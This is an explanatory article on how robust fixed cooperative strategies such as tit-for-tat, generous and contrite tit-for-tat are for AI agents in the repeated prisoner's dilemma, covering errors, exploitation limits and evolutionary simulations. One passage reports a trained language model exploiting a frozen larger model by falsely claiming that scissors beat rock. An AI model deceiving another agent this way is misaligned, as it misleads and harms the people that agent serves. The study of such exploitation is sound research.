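# How robust fixed cooperative strategies are for AI agents under errors and exploitation

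## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what it means to hardcode cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both act selfishly. Its repeated form is the standard model of cooperation between parties who keep meeting. The model applies to AI agents (software that takes actions on a user's behalf) when they trade, negotiate or share a resource with agents that serve somebody else. A developer can give such an agent a fixed strategy, which is a rule that chooses each move from the history of the game. The agent may therefore react to its opponent, but its rule is set before play begins and doesn't change. The opponent may be adaptive, meaning that it changes its own rule in response to what it observes or earns. An agent with a fixed rule has to cope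 with adaptive opponents as well as with ordinary mistakes.

### One round and many

In a single round, both players choose at the same moment to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). The four payoffs have traditional names: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating against a defector. The usual values are these, with the player's own payoff in each cell:

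| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defection earns a higher score than cooperation against both a cooperator (5 against 3) and a defector (1 against 0), so a player who cares only about the current round defects. Two such players get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The values also satisfy 2R > T + S, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

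Repetition changes the game because a move can now affect what the other player does later. If the game continues with probability δ after every round, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 gives ten rounds on average. The uncertain ending matters because if both players knew which round was the last, neither would have a reason to cooperate in it. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

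The crudest way to hardcode cooperation is to always cooperate (ALLC). Against a player who always defects (ALLD), ALLC gets 0 every round while the defector gets 5, and ALLC keeps cooperating anyway. If a share x of the players use ALLC and the rest use ALLD, an ALLC player averages 3x per round and an ALLD player averages 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors therefore average 1 + x more per round than cooperators, whatever the mix.

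Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against ALLD it loses the opening round and defects from then on. With δ = 0.9, the expected totals over a whole game are:

| Total earned by | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **ALLD** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

A player who always defects (ALLD) against TFT gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14, while cooperating would earn 30. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 26. In general, ALLD has no advantage against TFT once δ reaches (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half here, and alternation has none once δ reaches (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds here. When δ is at least two thirds, no strategy earns more against TFT than steady cooperation.

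### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments to compare strategies. Entrants submitted computer programs, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a player that moved at random. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and TFT, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, came top. The second drew 63 strategies from people who could read about the earlier result but did not know how long their matches would last. TFT won again. It can never outscore an opponent within a match, because it never defects more often than the other player has, but it won by scoring well with a great many partners.

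Axelrod's tournaments are good evidence that TFT does well among reciprocators who make no mistakes, but weak evidence for anything wider. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. TFT won about 63% of the replays. A more elaborate relative of it, entered by Otto Borufsen, won about 31%, so it could have won the original tournament with different random numbers. The field was also highly cooperative. Its programs cooperated in 75% of their moves, and many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with TFT. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, cooperation dropped to 65% and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of TFT. In a field of 272 strategies without such flips, Borufsen's program was the best of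 the original entries at sixteenth, and strategies that researchers had trained by computer search took most of the places above it.

### Code, instructions and training

A developer who wants an AI agent to cooperate by a fixed rule can write the rule as code, state it as a standing instruction, or train the agent to behave that way. Only the first is literally "hardcoding", though the term can loosely cover the other two.

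The working part of Rapoport's program is one line of Fortran that sets the output equal to the opponent's previous move. Language models can now write such programs. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe strategies in plain English, then had GPT-4o turn each description into a Python function. These functions play the matches with no language model involved.

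A standing instruction is a sentence in the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it acts. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) added single-sentence instructions to a neutral description of the repeated game. When told "Be a saint", four of the five models cooperated in every situation. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, still defected after a round in which the other player had exploited it. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five almost always defected. A single sentence can therefore strongly change a model's behavior, but the model has to interpret it, and whoever controls the prompt can replace it.

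Training stores the rule in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, one purely self-interested and one morally motivated. The researchers worked out which moves would maximise each type's utility in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trained the model further on those moves. The weights don't change once training stops, and in that sense the agent has a fixed strategy. But people have to infer that strategy from the agent's behaviour, because they can't read it in the weights as they could in a line of Fortran.

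### Why fix a rule in advance

The most practical reason to hardcode a strategy is that developers can inspect it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, point out that developers can read a coded strategy, test it and reject it before any agent uses it. They add that agents in settings such as a shared, rate-limited online service decide too quickly and too often for users to approve each action, so it is more natural for humans to oversee the policy. This advantage applies mainly to code, because a prompted or trained agent may behave differently in a new case, however many cases a developer has tested.

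A fixed rule is also predictable, and predictability can work as a commitment. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* argues that other players can easily identify TFT and foresee what it will do, so their best reply is to always cooperate. This holds only if the rule retaliates against defection and the opponent recognises the rule, since a threat the opponent doesn't know about can't deter them. ALLC is the most predictable cooperator, but it never retaliates, so a player who recognises it does best to always defect.

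This second condition raises the worry about exploitation, because a learner can practise against an opponent whose strategy stays fixed. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a game in which two players divide coins. Each player is privately given rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose a split. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, only to raise its own reward against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model was gaining at the large one's expense. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, and the large model gave way.

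The same researchers then froze a different opponent that they had trained to reciprocate, and set a new learner against it. This learner ended up cooperating, since nothing else it found scored higher. Both opponents were fixed, so that alone cannot explain why GPT-OSS-120B was exploited. The difference was in how each opponent responded to attempts to exploit it. This result does not prove that the reciprocating agent is safe from exploitation, though, because the learner may have missed a weakness.

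Willis and colleagues observe that a fixed algorithm adapts within a game if it takes the history of play as input, and that it fails to adapt only when play enters a situation its conditions do not cover.

### A strategy as five numbers

A memory-one strategy looks back only one round. It consists of a probability of cooperating in the first round and a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each outcome lists the player's own move first, so CD means "I cooperated and the other defected".

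| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **ALLD** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TFT** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Grim** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grim cooperates until either side defects and then defects forever. It differs from TFT only in its response to DC. Strategies that randomise have probabilities of cooperating between 0 and 1. Generous tit-for-tat, for instance, replaces TFT's zeros with a small probability of cooperating.

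The five numbers can also describe agents whose rule nobody wrote down. Pal and colleagues put each of the five situations to each language model fifty times and counted the cooperative answers. With no special instruction, GPT-4o's answers matched Grim exactly. Watching it play other cooperators would not have revealed this, because ALLC, TFT and Grim all begin by cooperating and continue after CC. They differ only in how they respond after either player defects, which never happens when they play each other without errors.

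### Two kinds of error

An implementation error occurs when a player intends one move but makes the other. Both players see the move actually made, so they still agree about the history. A perception error occurs when a player makes the intended move but the other player sees it wrongly. The two players then have different records of the game, and a TFT player may retaliate against an opponent who cooperated.

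The error rate ε is the probability that any one move goes wrong in one of these ways. Even a small rate is likely to cause errors over a long match. With ε = 0.01, two players make an average of two errors between them in 100 rounds (200 moves), and the chance of no errors is about 13%. Willis and colleagues used an implementation error rate of 0.1 in their noisy matches, over 1,000 rounds.

### Equilibrium and selection

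A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can earn more by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the one-shot game, but the repeated game has many. With δ = 0.9, two TFT players are in equilibrium because no strategy earns more than 30 against TFT. Two ALLD players are also in equilibrium, earning 10 each. Two ALLC players are not, since either could switch to ALLD and earn 50.

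An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) has to meet a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium. If E(A, B) is what strategy A earns against strategy B, then A is an ESS when, for every other strategy B, either E(A, A) > E(B, A), or the two are equal and E(A, B) > E(B, B). The second condition is a tie-break, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses a small game to show why it is needed. Two players who both use strategy 1 get 2 each, and every other pairing pays 1 each. A population in which everyone uses strategy 2 is in Nash equilibrium, because a lone user of strategy 1 also earns 1. But selection doesn't remove that mutant, and when a second one appears, the two can earn 2 from each other and spread. A mutant that earns exactly what the residents earn can also become more common by chance, which is called neutral drift.

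The ESS definition doesn't describe how a population changes over time. Replicator dynamics are one model of this, for populations so large that chance has a negligible effect. Each type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. If half the population cooperates and half defects in the one-shot game, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3. The overall average is 2.25, so the cooperators' share falls from one half to one third, and a generation later to about 18%. In the ten-round game, if the population is split evenly between TFT and ALLD, TFT players average 19.5 and defectors 12, so TFT's share rises from one half to about 62%.

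In small populations, chance affects which strategy survives, and the Moran process models this. Every player plays every other. The process then picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to total payoff, and removes a player at random to make room for the copy. Take two TFT players and one ALLD player with the totals given earlier. Each TFT player scores 39 and the defector scores 28, so the process copies a TFT player with probability 78/106, or about 74%. In this step, the defector disappears with a probability of about 25%, and a second defector replaces a TFT player with a probability of about 18%. Otherwise the population stays the same. The higher-scoring strategy is more likely to prevail but can still lose. Willis and colleagues ran their simulations this way until a single type remained. They allowed no mutation, so a type that had died out could not come back.

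### Three tests

These definitions yield three separate tests for a fixed cooperative strategy, and a strategy can do very well on one and badly on another.

A rule's self-play payoff, its average payoff per round against a copy of itself, measures how well it recovers from errors. Without errors, a cooperative rule earns 3. With implementation errors at ε = 0.01, ALLC still earns 2.99, because each error affects only the round in which it occurs. Grim earns about 1.04 in the long run. One of the two players makes an error once every 50 rounds on average, and after that both players defect until they both cooperate by mistake in the same round.

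Resistance to exploitation by one opponent reverses that order. The test is whether an opponent can earn more than it would from steady cooperation, and how much the fixed player loses as a result. The opponent may use any strategy, including one it has learned by practising against the fixed rule. ALLC fails completely, earning 0 a round while its opponent earns 5. Grim passes whenever the game is likely enough to continue. ALLD also passes, because nobody can exploit it, so passing means little unless the rule can also cooperate.

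A population that already uses a rule resists invasion if a few mutants with a different rule cannot spread, either by earning more than the residents or by drift. In the ten-round game, a TFT population easily keeps out rare defectors, because a defector earns 14 from each encounter with a resident, while residents earn 30 each when they meet. It has no such defence against ALLC, because without errors an ALLC mutant earns exactly as much as everyone else. If enough ALLC players accumulate by chance, the next defector to arrive can exploit them.

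## How errors break tit-for-tat and how much forgiveness repairs it

Two TFT players cooperate for as long as neither makes a mistake, but their rule has no way of dealing with one. Suppose that A and B both use TFT, that they have cooperated for nine rounds, and that A then defects by accident:

| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | D (by mistake) | C | 5 | 0 |
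| 11 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 13 | C | D | 0 | 5 |

In round 11, A copies B's cooperation and B copies A's defection. After that they swap roles every round, because each copies the other's last move. Each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

Only another error can end the alternation, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating, but if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect and earn 1 a round until the next error. An error during either mutual defection or mutual cooperation starts the alternation again.

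The players therefore alternate in every second stretch between errors, and the other stretches are split equally between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Over a long match, they spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half alternating, evenly divided between CD and DC. All four outcomes are equally common, so the self-play payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Errors by both players in the same round don't change these proportions.

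This result doesn't depend on the error rate ε, because rarer errors make each stretch longer without changing the share of play that each kind of stretch takes up. Two players who toss a coin for every move would also average 2.25. Perception errors have the same effect, because a TFT player who misreads a move makes the same wrong reply as one who slips. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that TFT's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise.

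This result holds in the long run, but in a short game the error rate matters a lot. A TFT player playing a copy of itself cooperates in round n with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, the average payoff is about 2.94 over ten rounds, 2.62 over 100 and 2.29 over 1,000. TFT is still a reasonable rule for short interactions between parties that rarely make errors.

The result also assumes that errors are symmetric, so that an intended defection fails as often as an intended cooperation. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, points out that this is often unrealistic. A player who wants to help may lack the funds, but a player who wants to refuse is unlikely to help by accident. If only cooperation can fail, no error brings the players back from mutual defection, so two TFT players end up defecting forever, with a payoff of 1 each per round.

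Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a computer tournament to find rules that cope better with noise. TFT did rather poorly, while generous rules, which cooperated more than their partners did, were quite effective. A tournament can show that generosity worked against a particular set of entrants, but not how much generosity is safe against an opponent looking for a weakness. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity with two other remedies: contrition and win-stay, lose-shift.

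### How much generosity is safe

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) plays like TFT, except that it forgives a defection with probability q. It is TFT at q = 0 and ALLC at q = 1. Raising q speeds recovery from errors but also reduces the opponent's penalty for defecting.

Molander found that some unconditional generosity repairs TFT without exposing the player to exploitation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund arrived at the same limit in their work on evolving populations, published in 1992. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* give it as

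q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)].

Each term comes from a different way of exploiting the rule. An opponent that has been cooperating with GTFT can defect once and then go back to cooperating. The defection gains it T − R, which is 2 here. In the next round, GTFT retaliates with probability 1 − q, and retaliation lowers the opponent's payoff by R − S, or 3. Because the opponent cooperates in that round, GTFT cooperates from the following round on. The opponent therefore gains on average from defecting if 2 is more than 3(1 − q), which happens when q is above 1/3.

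An opponent that always defects earns T whenever GTFT forgives and P whenever it doesn't. Its average is 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is more than the 3 from steady cooperation when q is above 1/2. The limit on q is the lower of the two thresholds, 1/3.

These two checks are enough, even against a sophisticated opponent. GTFT responds only to the opponent's last move, and Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, cite a general proof that at least one best reply to such a rule depends only on the replying player's own last move. The opponent therefore only has to choose what to do after cooperating and what to do after defecting, so the only candidates are always cooperating, always defecting and alternating.

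When q = 0.4, which lies between the two thresholds, an opponent that alternates between D and C can exploit GTFT. It earns 5 whenever it defects, because it has just cooperated and GTFT cooperates in return. When it cooperates, GTFT forgives the previous defection four times in ten, so the opponent averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Its overall average is 3.1, slightly more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. ALLD earns only 2.6 against the same rule, so a developer who tested this GTFT only against ALLD would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

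GTFT loses much more than the exploiter gains. At q = 0.4, it averages 2.1 against the alternating opponent, 0.9 less than under mutual cooperation, while the opponent gains just 0.1. At q = 1/3, the alternating opponent earns 3, the same as a cooperator, but GTFT gets only about 2.17. The limit of 1/3 removes the opponent's reason to exploit GTFT, but it doesn't protect GTFT from an indifferent or spiteful opponent. A value slightly below 1/3 at least makes steady cooperation strictly better for the opponent.

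The figure of 1/3 also assumes a very long game with very rare errors. When the continuation probability δ is below 1, the game may end before the retaliation comes, and a single defection raises the defector's expected payoff if 2 > 3δ(1 − q). With δ = 0.9, the limit on q falls to about 0.26. At δ = 2/3 it reaches zero, and TFT only just deters a player from alternating between defection and cooperation.

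Errors also lower the limit, because they reduce the difference between how GTFT treats cooperators and defectors. If both players make implementation errors in an endless game, the limit falls from about 0.325 at ε = 0.01 to about 0.23 at ε = 0.1. An agent in a noisy setting therefore needs to forgive more, even though the limit on how much it can forgive is lower.

The limit also depends on the payoffs. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, for example, a single defection benefits the opponent only when q is above 2/3, but permanent defection does so whenever q is above 1/2, so the second term sets the limit. A developer who misjudges what the other side could gain may therefore set q too high, and an opponent that learns by trial and error can discover this without seeing the rule.

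### What too little forgiveness costs

If one of two GTFT players defects by mistake, the other forgives with probability q, which restores cooperation, or retaliates with probability 1 − q. After a retaliation, the first player faces the same choice, and this continues until one of them forgives. The expected number of retaliations is (1 − q)/q, which is 2 at q = 1/3 and 9 at q = 0.1.

An error disrupts 1/q rounds on average, counting the original mistake. In each of these rounds one player earns 5 and the other 0, so each loses 0.5 on average compared with mutual cooperation. The two players together make an average of 2ε errors per round, so when errors are rare, each player loses about 2ε × 0.5/q, or ε/q, per round. For ε = 0.01 and q = 1/3, this loss is 0.03, which gives a self-play payoff of 2.97.

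Sigmund gives an exact method that also works when errors are common. Let p be the probability that a player cooperates after the other player cooperates, and r the probability that it cooperates after the other defects, with errors included. Against a copy of itself, the player cooperates at a long-run rate of s = r/(1 − p + r). The two players' moves in each round are statistically independent, so the payoff is 3s² + 5s(1 − s) + (1 − s)². For q = 1/3 and ε = 0.1, p is 0.9 and r is about 0.367, so s is about 0.786 and the payoff is about 2.74.

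The table gives self-play payoffs calculated in this way, next to what an exploiter would earn against the same rule in a long game without errors:

| q | Retaliations per error | Self-play, ε = 0.01 | Self-play, ε = 0.1 | Alternating opponent earns | ALLD earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (TFT)** | no limit | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| **0.1** | 9 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| **0.2** | 4 | 2.95 | 2.65 | 2.80 | 1.80 |
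| **1/3** | 2 | 2.97 | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| **0.4** | 1.5 | 2.98 | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.60 |
| **1 (ALLC)** | 0 | 2.99 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

When errors are rare, a little forgiveness brings most of the gain. At ε = 0.01, raising q from 0 to 0.1 increases the self-play payoff by 0.66, and raising it further to 1/3 adds only 0.06. A developer who is unsure of the payoffs can therefore stay well below the limit and lose little. At ε = 0.1, staying at q = 0.1 loses more, because raising q to 1/3 would add 0.22. But 1/3 is too generous to be safe at that error rate, and a rule at the corrected limit of 0.23 gets about 2.67 in self-play.

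### From defection to generosity in a simulated population

So far a designer has chosen q. In 1992 Nowak and Sigmund asked whether selection would produce a similar value without a designer. They started with 100 random rules of the form (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and q the probability of cooperating after it defects. TFT is (1, 0), ALLD is (0, 0) and GTFT is (1, q). Nowak and Sigmund kept every probability in the random rules strictly between 0 and 1 to represent unavoidable error. The rules played infinitely long games with the usual payoffs, and their shares of the population changed by replicator dynamics.

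In most runs the rule closest to ALLD took over. The outcome changed when the starting set included a rule very close to TFT, which Nowak and Sigmund called "the pivot, rather than the aim, of an evolution towards cooperation." The defectors still grew rapidly at first and almost wiped out the reciprocators. But once they had eliminated the rules they could exploit, they met only each other and a few TFT-like players. The TFT-like rule then recovered and displaced them, but it was later replaced by the rule closest to (1, 1/3), where evolution stopped.

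Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, replicated the result with 121 rules spaced evenly across the possible values of p and q, using 0.01 and 0.99 in place of 0 and 1. The rule (0.99, 0.01), an imperfect TFT, had effectively eliminated the defectors by generation 250. Increasingly generous rules then took over, first (0.99, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2) and finally (0.99, 0.3), which still dominated the population when the run ended after 12,000 generations.

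The payoffs show why strict TFT has to spread before a more forgiving rule can. Against imperfect defectors, (0.01, 0.01), imperfect TFT earns 1.02 a round, while the defectors earn 1.03 from one another. TFT loses almost nothing against defectors and gains a lot against other TFT players, so in a population of only these two rules, it starts to grow once its share reaches just under 1%. The more forgiving rule (0.99, 0.3) earns only 0.73 against the same defectors, while they earn 2.21 from it, so it needs a share of about 29% before it can grow. Sigmund describes TFT as a catalyst, without which GTFT could never beat ALLD.

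Once the defectors have gone, strict retaliation becomes a disadvantage. The imperfect TFT earns 2.25 against a copy of itself, but a newcomer playing (0.99, 0.1) earns 2.81 against the imperfect TFT because it ends many of the cycles of retaliation that two TFT players would prolong. This advantage depends on errors. Grim notes that a TFT player who never erred would block the whole progression, because selection would not favour a more generous rule.

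Sigmund uses the donation game to explain why generosity rises and then stops. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up c and the other player gains b. Against a rule (p, q), one extra act of cooperation loses the player c but raises the chance of receiving help in the next round by p − q, an expected gain of b(p − q). Cooperating more therefore raises a player's payoff when p − q is greater than c/b. This condition holds easily against a strict population, so more cooperative mutants spread. As q rises, p − q shrinks, and with p close to 1 the advantage disappears at q = 1 − c/b. Both terms of the limit on generosity equal this value in the donation game. Above it, less cooperative mutants get higher payoffs and bring the population's generosity back down.

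The progression to GTFT depends on several favourable conditions, and a large enough population may be the hardest to meet. In Grim's replication, the share of (0.99, 0.3) fell to less than a trillionth of its starting value before it recovered. This can happen in a model that tracks only each rule's share of the population, but a real population can't contain a fraction of a player. By Grim's estimate, the rule would have survived only in a population of hundreds of trillions of players, and even (0.99, 0.1) would have needed tens of thousands. In smaller populations, generous rules would have to reappear by mutation after the defectors had gone.

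The outcome also depends on the payoffs and the available rules. According to *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, under other payoffs several rules can coexist, or TFT can fail to suppress ALLD. Sometimes ALLD can invade the available rule closest to the ideal GTFT. Defection then returns, TFT defeats it again, and the population cycles.

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, tested the idea in finite populations where mutation keeps introducing new rules. They simulated 100 players with an implementation error rate of 0.01. When cooperation cost 0.2 of the benefit, the population spent much of its time either near ALLD or among generous rules. When it cost 0.6, defecting rules dominated. They also calculated that, when payoffs only slightly affect reproduction, selection most favours a generous rule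 if the cost is less than about a quarter of the benefit, and ALLD if it is more than two fifths. Generous rules resisted ALLD but could still give way after ALLC-like rules had spread by drift.

The 1992 simulations therefore show that selection can produce about as much forgiveness as the exploitation limit allows, but they are much weaker evidence that it usually will, especially where cooperation requires a large sacrifice.

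### Generosity among neighbours

In all these models, every player is equally likely to meet every other. Grim instead placed the same 121 rules on a 100-by-100 grid. Each cell played its immediate neighbours, then adopted the rule of its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had outscored it.

In the first version, the more generous rules tended to die out within a few generations because the grid was small. The usual winner was (0.99, 0.1). Unlike in the well-mixed population, it won without an imperfect TFT having to remove the defectors first.

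Grim's next version reduced the effect of early extinctions. It started with eight rules, and whenever one died out, a randomly chosen replacement appeared across an eighth of the grid. Almost every run settled on a value of q between 0.4 and 0.6. In a third version, Grim placed a random rule in a cluster of six cells each generation, and the winners were usually (0.99, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.6).

These values are well above 1/3 because rules can invade in clusters. On the grid, GTFT with q = 1/3 has the highest self-play payoff of all the rules that a single invading cell cannot displace. But a block of only four cells with q = 0.5 can take over a field of it. Players inside a generous block mostly meet one another, so they get the higher self-play payoff that a lone generous player would miss. In Grim's surveys, the upper limit was about q = 2/3, beyond which small clusters of other rules could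 take over the field. Grim found this limit by testing particular cluster shapes on a computer and offers no proof of it.

Despite this result, q = 0.6 is unsafe for an agent that may meet a deliberate exploiter. In a long match against that rule, an alternating opponent and ALLD would each earn 3.4 a round, more than they would by cooperating honestly. Two features of Grim's grid protected the rule from such exploiters. Every rule on the grid responded only to the other player's last move, so none could alternate regardless of what its neighbour did. Neighbours also copied one another's rules, so a successful exploiter soon had other exploiters next to it. An agent that deals with outsiders on a network lacks both protections.

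### Equilibria among rules that use only the opponent's last move

TFT, GTFT, ALLC and ALLD are all reactive strategies, which choose each move based only on the opponent's previous move. Lesigang and colleagues worked out exactly when a reactive strategy is in Nash equilibrium with a copy of itself, for additive games with any finite number of actions. In an additive game, a player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on its own action and another that depends on the opponent's. The donation game is additive because a player loses c if it cooperates and gains b if its opponent does.

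For the donation game with two actions, their conditions yield three classes of equilibrium:

| Actions used in self-play | Condition on the rule (p, q) | Example with b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation only** | p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b | GTFT with q up to 2/3 |
| **Defection only** | q = 0 and p ≤ c/b | ALLD |
| **Both** | p − q = c/b | (0.8, 0.47) |

Rules in the first class must also start by cooperating if their long-run behaviour depends on the opening move, as TFT's does. Among reactive rules that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves, the class contains only TFT and every GTFT up to the generosity limit, so the limit is exact within this family. Rules in the third class are equalizers, which give every opponent the same long-run payoff.

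The proof rests on a simplification that only additive games allow. In these games, total payoffs depend on how often each player takes each action, not on their order, so one can test whether a reactive strategy is an equilibrium by comparing its self-play payoff with what opponents earn by repeating a single action forever. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are not additive, because additivity requires T + S to equal R + P, and here the sums are 5 and 4. Checking GTFT only against ALLC and ALLD would therefore wrongly suggest that it is an equilibrium for any q up to 1/2, even though the alternating opponent already profits at q = 0.4.

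Lesigang and colleagues also simulated a donation game with a third action, moderate cooperation, which gave a benefit of 2 at a cost of 0.5. Full cooperation cost 1 and gave a benefit that they varied from 2.2 to 4. In a population of 100, they introduced a mutant with a random reactive strategy at each of 100 million steps. When full cooperation gave only slightly more than moderate cooperation, equilibria that used the moderate action were the most common. As the benefit of full cooperation grew, fully cooperative equilibria replaced them.

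Mutants displaced equalizers more often than any other class. Fully cooperative equilibria were much harder to displace, but this explains only part of their success. When full cooperation gave a benefit of 3.5, mutants invaded fully cooperative and moderate equilibria about equally often, yet the fully cooperative ones were far more common. Random mutation produced them more often because their conditions were easier to satisfy.

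## Contrition: accepting punishment for one's own mistakes

TFT and GTFT look only at the opponent's last move, so they can't tell whether a defection was unprovoked or a response to an earlier defection. Contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT) retaliates only if the opponent was in the wrong. If it defects by mistake, it cooperates while the opponent punishes it. To do this, it must track each player's standing, the game theorists' term for whether a player is in the wrong.

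### The rules of standing

Both players begin in good standing. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, update each player's standing after every round by these rules:

- A player who cooperated is in good standing, whatever happened before.
- A player who defected is in good standing only if it was already in good standing and the other player was in bad standing. Its defection was then justified.
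- A player who defected in any other situation is in bad standing.

A player in bad standing must cooperate once to regain good standing. Until then it has no right to defect, even if the other player is also in bad standing.

Contrite tit for tat (CTFT) cooperates in the first round and afterward defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. Boerlijst and colleagues credit the rule to Robert Sugden's 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a modified tit for tat of this kind can be evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes.

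### A slip between two contrite players

Suppose that A and B both use CTFT and that A defects by mistake in round 10:

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's standing afterwards | B's standing afterwards | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | C | C | good | good | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | D (by mistake) | C | bad | good | 5 | 0 |
| 11 | C | D | good | good | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | C | C | good | good | 3 | 3 |

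In round 11, B retaliates and A cooperates. B's defection is justified, so B keeps its good standing, and A regains its own by cooperating. The mistake disrupts two rounds, and each player loses 1 point compared with steady cooperation. Two GTFT players with q = 1/3 lose an average of 1.5 points each per mistake. To match CTFT's 1-point loss, they would need q = 1/2, which is above the safe limit.

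CTFT's self-play payoff is about 2.98 with implementation errors at ε = 0.01 and 2.81 at ε = 0.1. It is also no easier to exploit than TFT. If a CTFT player makes no errors, it is never in bad standing, so it plays exactly as TFT would against any opponent.

Both players also have good reason to go through with the punishment. If A defected again in round 11, it would earn 1 instead of 0, but it would still be in bad standing and have to take the 0 later. Taking the 0 at once is better when the continuation probability δ is above 1/3. B earns 5 by retaliating and would earn only 3 by forgiving, and retaliating does not reduce what B earns later because A accepts it.

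When one of two TFT players defects by mistake, the other has no such reason to retaliate. If δ is above two thirds, it does better by forgiving and returning to cooperation than by starting a run of alternating defections. A self-interested player would therefore abandon TFT just when the rule requires punishment. Boerlijst and colleagues use this argument to show that TFT is never an ESS when players make mistakes.

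### A misread move

Now suppose that nobody slips, but A misreads B's cooperation in round 10 as a defection:

| Round | A plays | B plays | In A's record | In B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | C | C (A sees D) | B is in bad standing | both are in good standing |
| 11 | D | C | both are in good standing | A is in bad standing |
| 12 | C | D | B is in bad standing | both are in good standing |
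| 13 | D | C | both are in good standing | A is in bad standing |

In round 11, A thinks it is punishing B, but B sees an unprovoked defection. B retaliates in round 12, when A considers the matter settled, so A treats the retaliation as a new offence. From round 11 on, each player averages 2.5 points per round, as two TFT players do after a mistake.

With perception errors alone, CTFT behaves identically to TFT and has the same self-play payoff. A CTFT player that makes every move as intended is never in bad standing by its own record, however many moves it misreads. It therefore regards all its defections as justified, shows no contrition, and copies the last move it saw.

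GTFT doesn't have this problem because it never asks who started a quarrel. After a slip or a misreading, each retaliation has the same probability q of being the last. A misreading even does slightly less damage than a slip, since the misread move was itself cooperative. The self-play payoffs are:

| | Slips, ε = 0.01 | Slips, ε = 0.1 | Misreadings, ε = 0.01 | Misreadings, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
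| **TFT** | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| **GTFT (q = 1/3)** | 2.97 | 2.74 | 2.98 | 2.84 |
| **CTFT** | 2.98 | 2.81 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

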